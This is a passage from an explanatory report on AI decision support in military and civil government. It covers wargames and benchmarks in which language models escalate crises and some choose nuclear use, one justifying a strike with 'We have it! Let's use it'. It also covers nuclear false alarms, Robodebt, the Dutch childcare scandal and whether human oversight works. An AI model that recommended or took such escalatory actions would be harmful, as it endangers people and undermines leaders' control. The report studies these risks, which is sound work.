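All five models escalated at the start, even when the scenario contained no attack, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. With GPT-3.5, the average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from 10 to 26. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern the researchers could predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.2% of their actions or fewer. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, giving "We have it! Let's use it" as its reasoning in one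 case.

The average score can mislead a ministry that uses it to choose a model. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.8 without any violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat received a lower, and so seemingly safer, score of 4.4 despite some nuclear attacks. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions, so its many small provocations added up to more than Llama-2-Chat's few attacks.

The prompts account for some of the escalation. Even in the "neutral" scenario, some nations had instructions to change the world order and others to preserve it. But the models never received the scores, and no rule rewarded them for escalating. Rivera and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that writers on international relations have paid more attention to how conflicts escalate than to how they calm down, and that models learned this emphasis from their training text.

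The experiment had no human players. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis game without nuclear options. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put it more mildly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, writing that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive. The comparison doesn't show what the experts would have done after reading a model's advice.

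### Different advice for different countries

The 2025 benchmark from CSIS and the data company Scale AI tests something closer to advice. Jensen and colleagues wrote 400 short scenarios, such as a border dispute over land with valuable resources, and asked what a named country should do. They swapped the countries to produce 66,473 questions for seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two were among the most restrained, while Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force much more often.

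When the choice was between force and no force, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern largely held when the researchers compared only the scenarios that all five countries shared.

This is not necessarily prejudice, since countries differ in strength and circumstances. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to score against, so they could measure how the models differed but could not tell which one gave good advice.

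The recommendations also depended on which options were listed. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was to refrain from it, but usually chose to threaten force when that was offered as a third option. An official who asks a model to compare two courses of action may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who lists three.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's games, published in February 2026, are the most detailed of these experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

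On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and neither player saw the other's choice until both had moved. Once a player reached the nuclear options, there was a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed its action up by one to three steps. The opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

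At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of games. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule turned into an attack on cities.

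GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently depending on whether a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With one, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons every time. Payne concludes that a model can look safe under one time frame and dangerous under another. That is a good reason to test both. He acknowledges, however, that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

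### How the rules rewarded escalation

The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Making a concession therefore tended to lose territory unless the opponent also made one. Threats to destroy cities had their full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which made first use more rewarding. The models received the names of the options without their values, but they also received past moves and the territorial balance, so they could have learned that escalation gained territory.

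The deadline gave the losing side a further incentive. Let victory be worth 1 and defeat 0, and let L be the cost of a nuclear strike on the same scale. If a last-turn strike has a probability q of reversing the result, a losing player gains by striking when

q > L

The rules effectively set L at zero, because the game ended before the opponent could retaliate. A strike with even a 1% chance of success was therefore better than certain defeat. For a real government, L would include the destruction of its own cities. GPT-5.2 tried to stop short of all-out war, which suggests that its training led it to account for some such cost even though the rules did not.

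Some scenarios also included fairly direct recommendations to take nuclear action. In one, the player was told that the side striking first "will likely survive and dominate". In another, the player was reminded of the taboo against nuclear weapons, then told that all options must be considered when the alternative is national destruction.

The rules can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because different models behaved differently under them. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons.

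GPT-5.2 was also tested in the 2026 nuclear benchmark, where every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average. With a 2% chance of nuclear use each turn, about 20% of 11-turn games would include it, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its deadline games. Having more turns in which to use them therefore explains only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the scenarios, the scoring and the opponents.

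### The same nuclear question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios for the nuclear benchmark, which CSIS and Scale AI published in August 2026. About half concerned escalation, and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. By changing the countries and adding sentences, they turned these into 9,514 questions, which they put to eight models five times each. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

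The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Many of the recommendations changed when the researchers simply repeated the question with the options in a new order:

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear in some runs, non-nuclear in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
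| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation. In the other 20% of cases, the recommendation goes into the briefing with no indication that four runs out of five would advise against it.

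The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary. A ministry could lower this setting and get the same answer nearly every time, but it would then no longer see how easily the answer could have been different. A more consistent model also isn't necessarily more restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

The share of nuclear recommendations varied widely by country. Averaged over all models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had less effect. It raised the share by about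 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five.

Good advice on one subject didn't carry over to another. Nearly every answer advised countries against building nuclear weapons, yet Gemini and GLM rejected arms control agreements about 70% of the time. The fixed options probably exaggerate this opposition. When the researchers let models write their own answer to a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms control responses, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

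### From a model's choice to a leader's decision

In the games run by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne, the model played the leader. In the two benchmarks, it recommended an action, but nobody received the recommendation. None of these four experiments measures how a leader advised by a model would behave.

The effect of AI advice on nuclear threats could be small or large. In a hypothetical example, leaders without AI make nuclear threats in 2% of serious crises, and a model recommends them in 20%. If leaders accept a tenth of those recommendations in crises where they would otherwise have held back, the rate doubles to about 4%, even though most of the recommendations persuade no one. The rate could fall if the recommendations instead shock leaders into examining the crisis more carefully.

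Advice can also influence a leader who rejects it. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. A minister who rejects a suggested nuclear threat and chooses an air strike may feel moderate, even though the air strike would have looked like the extreme choice if the tool had not suggested the threat.

An experiment could test this by giving two groups of officials the same crisis, but giving only one group a model's options. Researchers would compare what the groups decided, how long they took and what further information they asked for. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together. Until researchers run them, the existing results are mainly useful for choosing and testing models. They show that one answer from one model is a poor basis for advice. Developers have released newer models since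 these tests.

### How AI advice could calm a crisis

Governments sometimes mistake an opponent's fear for aggression. A country that disperses its missiles to protect them may look as if it is preparing to launch them. An adviser who asks how the crisis looks to the opponent can expose this mistake, but few people want to make the enemy's case in a tense cabinet meeting, where doing so could hurt their careers. A language model can write that case in minutes without facing this risk.

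Payne's games show that models can do this at least sometimes. In one, Claude wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as plans for a first strike, and de-escalated. In another, it identified a dangerous spiral but then escalated sharply to protect its reputation. The second response could still be useful as advice, because a minister can take the diagnosis seriously and reject the recommendation. This is an advantage of decision support over a model that acts alone.

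The models' forecasts were also fairly good. Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were close to the actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. But the opponents were language models, which may be easier for a language model to predict than a frightened president. Some misses were severe. Just before GPT-5.2's final escalation in one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, but predicted only another threat.

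AI might also slow a crisis by giving officials more time to discuss overnight reports and contact the other side. As with targeting, this helps only if leaders don't use the saved time to decide sooner.

The case for using language models to give calming advice in a crisis is plausible but largely untested. It is strongest for tasks that regional experts can check, such as listing reasons why an adversary might feel threatened, and weaker for predicting what the adversary will do next.

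### Three false alarms

Nuclear early warning is an older form of decision support. Satellites and radars look for missile launches, computers combine the reports, and officers assess the result for a leader. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the leader may have only minutes to decide.

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused American displays to show incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing, but the sensors again showed none.

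In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He later explained that he didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket exhaust.

Better image recognition might have helped in 1983, if its developers had trained it on sunlit clouds. It would not have helped in the two American cases, because the sensors were working and the fault lay between them and the screen. Software that drew on the faulty feed might have reported an attack with high confidence. Officers caught those errors because they could check the sensors separately.

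### Why a good detector still gives false warnings

Rare attacks pose the same problem as rare rocket launchers: most alarms are false even with an excellent detector. Suppose a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. How far an officer should believe an alarm then depends on how likely an attack was that day:

| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
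|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

Petrov's reasoning used the left-hand column. He thought an attack of that kind very unlikely, so he doubted the alarm.

The detector's figures would be uncertain too. Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to estimate the 99.9% from test launches and simulations. The false alarm rate could also rise in a crisis, when both sides move forces and hold exercises. If it rose tenfold, the 50% in the middle row would fall to 9%.

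Before any alarm sounds, officers estimate the chance of an attack from political and military intelligence, which language models increasingly help to summarise. If a model's summary exaggerates an adversary's hostility, officers might raise that estimate from one in a million to one in 10,000. They would then judge an alarm as likely to be true as false, when they would otherwise have judged the same alarm almost certainly false. AI can therefore change how officers interpret a nuclear warning without being connected to the warning system.

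### What the nuclear pledges leave open

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, which covered all actions critical to informing such decisions and carrying them out.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form by August 2026 that people would keep control of nuclear use. The seven were the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea had made no such statement.

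These pledges reject a machine that decides by itself to launch, but they are much less clear about one that shapes what the leader knows. For example, a president might have eight minutes to respond to a warning. Software has combined the sensor reports and removed some as noise. A language model has summarised the adversary's recent behaviour and drafted three options, all of them military. If the president picks one, a person has made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but without seeing the discarded reports or the option of waiting.

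The 2022 wording covers more, because filtering reports and drafting options both inform the decision. But it doesn't define which actions are "critical" or how much a person must do to count as involved. An officer who only glances at the software's assessment before forwarding it might meet the requirement.

Governments also can't easily check one another's promises, since no state is likely to let a rival inspect its warning centre. They may even see an advantage in weaker human control. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it leaves people less able to back down.

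States could make a more specific pledge to keep at least one independent check on nuclear alarms, which would use no AI and share no data feed with the main warning system. Officers could then check an alarm as their predecessors did in 1979 and 1980. States could also promise that every nuclear warning would identify the parts that depend on a model's output. A rival still couldn't verify either promise, but a government's own officers would know what they were entitled to check before they alerted the president.

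## Decision support in civil government

A benefits agency decides thousands of cases every week, while a president may never face a nuclear warning. The agency therefore has far more past cases for testing its software, but it can also repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone outside notices a pattern.

### From matched records to an appeal

Suppose an agency wants to find people who earned too much to qualify for a benefit they received. It first matches its records with the tax office's. The software compares names, birth dates and addresses, and sometimes links the records of two different people. If it links 2 million records and gets 0.1% wrong, 2,000 claimants will have a stranger's earnings on their file. A correct link can also mislead if one office records income by the year and the other by the fortnight.

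The software then produces a result for each claim. It may apply a fixed rule, such as "subtract half of all earnings above 100 dollars", which anyone can check by hand. A learned model compares the claim with past ones and gives it a risk score, which raises the same problems as a confidence score for identifying a rocket launcher. An agency may set the cut-off for flagging claims by how many files its staff can open. If they can open 5,000 a year, the software flags the 5,000 highest scores, whether 4,000 of those claims contain errors or only 400.

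An official then reviews the flagged claim. If the official sees only the matched tax record that caused the flag, the record will seem to support it. The claimant can often tell that the record is wrong but may first hear of it in a letter demanding money. If the letter gives a total without the dates and earnings behind it, the claimant can't find the mistake.

Appeals correct some errors, but they are a poor measure of how many errors an agency makes. Suppose an agency sends 50,000 debt notices, of which 10,000 are wrong, and 5% of the people wrongly charged appeal and win. The agency cancels 500 notices, so a manager who counts successful appeals sees an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 20%. The other 9,500 people may have missed the deadline, lost their payslips or assumed the computer was right. To estimate the true rate, the agency has to check a random sample of all notices,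 including those nobody disputed.

### Robodebt: an unlawful rule applied automatically

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of social security. The government piloted it in 2015, expanded it with an online platform in September 2016 and stopped its central practice, income averaging, in November 2019.

The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. If the recipient didn't supply the missing detail, the software spread the total evenly over the period of employment on record. In an invented example, a shop worker earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The tax record shows A$19,500 for the year, or an average of A$750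 a fortnight:

| | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$750 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$175 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$4,225 |

The worker reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned A$750 every fortnight. But many people on benefits have irregular work, and for them averaging could produce a debt they did not owe.

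The department produced these debts with fixed rules, not a learned model. The government had hoped to use AI, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, but Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency, warned that the data might not be good enough. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a system of business rules" and "extremely rigid". The software worked as designed, so testing it against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

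Officials could have found the problem by running the averaging rule on a few hundred old files and comparing the results with the debts that compliance officers had established from payslips. Before Robodebt, the department used mismatched tax data as a reason to open a file, and reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. Officers examined the file, contacted the recipient and could require information from employers, according to an extract from the inquiry's report published by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax data without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.

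The Robodebt scheme also needed a legal check, because a caseworker who checked the software's arithmetic would still have approved an unlawful debt. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. The inquiry's final report, summarised in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

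Appeals didn't stop the scheme quickly either. From 2017, some tribunal members rejected debts calculated by averaging, but their decisions were not published. The government did not appeal against them and kept using averaging for other people. A Federal Court case in late 2019 forced the government to act, and in 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. His government had an interest in stressing its predecessor's failures, but the scheme also failed to achieve its own aim. It was meant to save money and ended up costing A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

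The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and publish the business rules so that independent experts can examine them. Publication might have helped a great deal in this case, because an accountant or a welfare lawyer could have spotted the flaw in averaging from a one-page description. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government responded by considering a legal framework for automated decisions, and agreed in a separate privacy review to give people a right to request meaningful information about how they are made.

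### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a learned model and a harsh policy

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

This case did involve machine learning. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model was self-learning, so it adjusted its scoring as it processed examples, and it used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a feature. An official had to review applications with high scores but, according to Amnesty International, received no information about the reasons for those scores.

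A model of this kind can learn a bias from the way the agency chooses which applications to check. Suppose 5% of applications contain errors in each of two groups of 10,000, and officials check 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. They will find about 100 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. If the training data treat every unchecked application as correct, the first group appears twice as likely to make mistakes. The model then gives that group higher scores, and officials check it even more. The agency could detect this by checking random samples of both groups at the same rate.

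The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the ruinous repayments resulted from policy. DutchNews (2023) reports that the authority presumed working families were committing fraud if they made minor mistakes, such as sending documents late. A parent who couldn't account for a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. The highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019.

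In a hypothetical example, 100 families each receive €10,000 and each fail to document €200. If the authority reclaims only the undocumented part, the families repay €20,000 between them. If it reclaims everything, they repay €1 million. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families had to pay, but the total would still have been fifty times too high.

An official reviewing a flagged application could have looked for evidence of intent, since a missing receipt is weak evidence of fraud. Knowing that the applicant's nationality had raised the score would also have helped. But an official who noticed the weak evidence and the effect of nationality still worked under a policy that demanded full repayment.

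The first of parliament's two inquiries established what had happened. The second, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined how it could have happened. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the committee concluded that the cabinet and parliament had failed residents, that bodies such as the tax authority had acted unlawfully and that the courts had offered no protection. An audit of the model alone would have missed most of these failures.

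### Experiments with public officials

The Dutch case raised the suspicion that officials believe an algorithm most readily when it confirms a prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert.

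In the second experiment, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was about as strong when the prediction came from a human expert as when it came from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence, but it did not appear in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. None of the three experiments found that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert.

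The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because there was no comparable group of civil servants who hadn't heard about the scandal. The study's evidence for selective adherence comes from the public. Officials at other times and in other countries may also adhere selectively, but this study doesn't show that.

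If it does apply, a fair model could still produce unfair decisions. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 honest people in each of two groups, and officials approve 60 of the wrong flags in one group and 40 in the other. A test of the model alone would find the same number of wrong flags in each group, but one group would face 50% more false accusations.

Police officers in another Dutch experiment also followed advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, a mock predictive policing system gave officers recommendations, and they trusted and followed those that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust.

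An official who accepts the software's advice only when it agrees with their own intuition gains nothing from the software, because the final decisions are the same as the official would have made alone. If the official's intuition is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the software is right in 80, the final decisions are still right in only 70. The same habit would protect claimants from a system that was right only half the time.

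Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. They worked in business, not government, but the result suggests that agencies can't count on staff to notice a biased model case by case. A single biased recommendation can look reasonable, and the bias may be visible only in the statistics for hundreds of cases.

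The civilian results are as mixed as those from military samples. They give little support to the idea that officials blindly obey software, and just as little to the idea that they reliably correct it.

### Does a human reviewer protect the citizen?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks many laws rely on the second idea without evidence. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

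Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge which outputs are wrong, and their changes can make decisions worse. In 2025 Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. He was talking about online platforms, and Hindi (2025) relays his remarks in *Green*.

His second objection is that the requirement can legitimise a bad system. Suppose an agency wants to buy a fraud model that is wrong in half the cases it flags. Many people would object if the model cut off benefits by itself. The agency can answer that an official will review every case, and the purchase goes ahead. If the official then misses an error, the agency can blame the official, who may have had four minutes to review the case and no access to the original documents. The vendor can say its product only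 gave advice.

Defenders of human review reply that Green's examples show review done badly. Officials can catch errors if they have enough time, information the software lacked and the authority to reject its output. Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers could obtain payslips and question employers, which supports this view. The Dutch officials, by contrast, didn't know why they had been given a case. Small procedural details can also undermine officials' authority. If accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature, officials will probably accept more flags.

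This reply seems right about what makes review effective, but effective review is expensive. An agency that issues 200,000 notices a year and needs three hours to review each one properly would need 600,000 hours of work, or about 375 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each. If the agency bought the software to avoid employing those people, it has a strong incentive to shorten the review.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval. Supporters of human review can accept this, because a well-designed review should pass such a test. The requirement would delay some useful systems and cost money, so it makes more sense for software that can stop a family's income than for software that sorts post.

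Even excellent review of individual cases could not fix the averaging rule, which was unlawful for everyone wrongly charged under it and which caseworkers had no power to repeal. Someone also has to review the rule itself and have the power to stop the whole scheme.

### Language models for consultations, briefings and drafts

Governments have tried language models mainly on the paperwork that surrounds decisions. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts documents and summarises emails and meetings. In results published by the Government Digital Service in June 2025, participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a 7.5-hour working day.

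That figure is the time people believed they had saved. Someone who drafts a briefing in ten minutes instead of an hour may report saving 50 minutes, but if the draft needs half an hour of checking, the real saving is 20. A person who skips the checking will report the full 50, so careless use can look more productive than careful use.

The Department for Business and Trade ran a closer evaluation of the same product, also published in 2025. It found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive. With the tool, the staff observed wrote summaries faster and better but analysed data more slowly and less accurately. The evaluation observed only a small number of people, and the models behind the product have since improved, so the result may not hold for current models.

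A better test compares the output with human work without telling the graders which is which. Australia's corporate regulator did this in early 2024 with summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The human summaries scored 81%, and those by Meta's Llama 2 scored 47%. The test used only five submissions and the model is long out of date, but a department could cheaply repeat the method with whatever model it plans to use.

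Public consultations are an obvious use for AI, because officials may have to read tens of thousands of responses. The British government built a tool called Consult that uses a language model to identify themes and sort responses into them. In 2025 it took about two hours to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

A tool that sorts and summarises public responses can be accurate on average and still omit something important. Suppose 50 of 50,000 responses warn that water cuts would endanger people on home kidney dialysis, and the tool files all 50 under "complaints about service". Its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, and a random check of 500 responses would probably miss all 50. A minister reading the summary would learn that customers were unhappy with the service, but not that water cuts would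 endanger dialysis patients. Asking officials to search separately for rare but serious warnings would help more than checking a larger random sample.

Fifty responses about dialysis don't deserve less weight than 5,000 copies of the same campaign letter. The tool can count how many responses raise each theme, but the minister has to decide how much weight each theme deserves.

### What European law requires

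Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one of the European Union's two main rules on human involvement in automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to tax and benefits agencies.

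Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency might try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities have rejected this in their guidance, which requires the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agency probably can't avoid Article 22 by calling a risk score "advice" if officials nearly always follow it.

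The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

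These duties are close to what defenders of human review ask for, but Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors. An agency could buy a compliant system, train its staff and still give them four minutes per file.

A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the AI Act, which doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply, because it concerns any automated processing of personal data. The Dutch model learned from data, so a similar system would probably come under both laws if it helped to decide who lost an allowance.

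The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since July, has moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a parent flagged by a model can rely on Article 22 and on national administrative law, but can't insist that the system meet Article 14.

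## Which parts of a decision to keep with people

Laws such as the AI Act require a person to oversee certain decisions but don't specify which parts of the work that person should do. A caseworker reviewing a debt might check the sums, look for facts the software lacks, or decide how much a family's hardship should count. Software will nearly always be better at the sums, but no one can calculate from the records how much hardship should count. This difference is the basis of a common argument for keeping people in charge.

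### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, which includes recognising a launcher in an image as well as forecasting an attack. Judgement means deciding what is worth predicting and how good or bad each outcome would be. The National Interest's short account of the research, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, explains that software can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

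The reasoning comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people eat more of it and buy more butter. Likewise, if software proposes a hundred times as many targets, somebody has to decide what to do about each one.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) writes that full automation may nevertheless be feasible if people can specify a decision in advance, in the form "if X then Y", and have plenty of data for recognising X. A commander who sets such a rule makes one judgement that covers thousands of cases. As prediction gets easier, judgement could then become concentrated in a few people at the top. If nobody can write the rule in advance, junior staff will have to make more judgements themselves.

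An earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), gives a military task for each combination of data and judgement:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Logistics and administration: software can do much of the work | Targeting: automation is risky because poor data cause errors |
| Difficult judgement | Intelligence and planning: people guide and check the software | Strategy and command: people have the advantage |

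A supply depot has records of thousands of deliveries, and everyone agrees that shells should arrive on time. Intelligence staff also have plenty of data, but they may disagree about what matters, or the mission may change. A cabinet deciding whether to defend an ally has few comparable cases and no agreed way to weigh its own soldiers' lives against the ally's survival.

Automation is tempting when the goal is clear but the data are poor. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. The programme's aim of shooting down incoming missiles was simple to state, but engineers couldn't know what the missiles and decoys would look like in an attack, and couldn't test the software under realistic conditions before a war.

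A task can also move from one category to another. Supply, for example, becomes harder to automate once an enemy starts attacking the roads. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to make automation harder on purpose, by corrupting data, changing their tactics or stirring up disputes over what a war is for.

By this argument, judgement should matter more, but armed forces may still invest less in it. Before the Iran war, for example, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams, which supplied some of that judgement, while the number of targets staff could process rose steeply.

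### When a language model recommends the aims

Goldfarb and Lindsay published their article before ChatGPT was released. After the release, Lindsay still thought AI was of little use for determining an organisation's mission and values. But a planner can now ask a language model for a campaign's objectives, ranked and with reasons, and get a plausible answer in seconds, so AI no longer offers only predictions.

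Their distinction can still be useful if it separates predicting what someone will prioritise from deciding what she should prioritise. A model trained on a minister's past decisions might predict that she will put the alliance before the budget, and she can say whether that is right. There is no recorded answer for testing the model on whether she *should* put the alliance first. The models in the CSIS nuclear benchmark often changed their advice when researchers repeated a question with the options in a new order. People's priorities can shift with wording too, but parliament can make a minister defend hers, and she can lose office over them.

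A model may still give useful advice about aims, for example by flagging that two of a commander's objectives conflict or that a plan leaves out refugees. The greater danger is a recommendation that looks technical but contains a hidden value judgement. Suppose software recommends striking a vehicle that has an 85% chance of being a launcher. Under the action threshold explained in the section on confidence scores, that advice makes sense only if a wrongful strike is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a missed launcher (0.85 / 0.15). A commander who considers it 20 times as bad should refuse, even if the 85% is accurate. Showing the 5.7 on the display would let the commander see the value judgement behind the recommendation.

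People also need to check that the software is solving the right problem. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives an example from medicine. A model used to track AIDS in Africa counted people's sexual contacts, when the number of *different* partners mattered more. Better data on total contacts would not have fixed this error.

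### When a human check makes decisions more accurate

Suppose a machine makes a two-way choice, such as "launcher" or "not a launcher", and a person can reverse it. Each reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one. If q is the share of overrides that are right, then

accuracy with overrides = machine accuracy + share overridden × (2q − 1)

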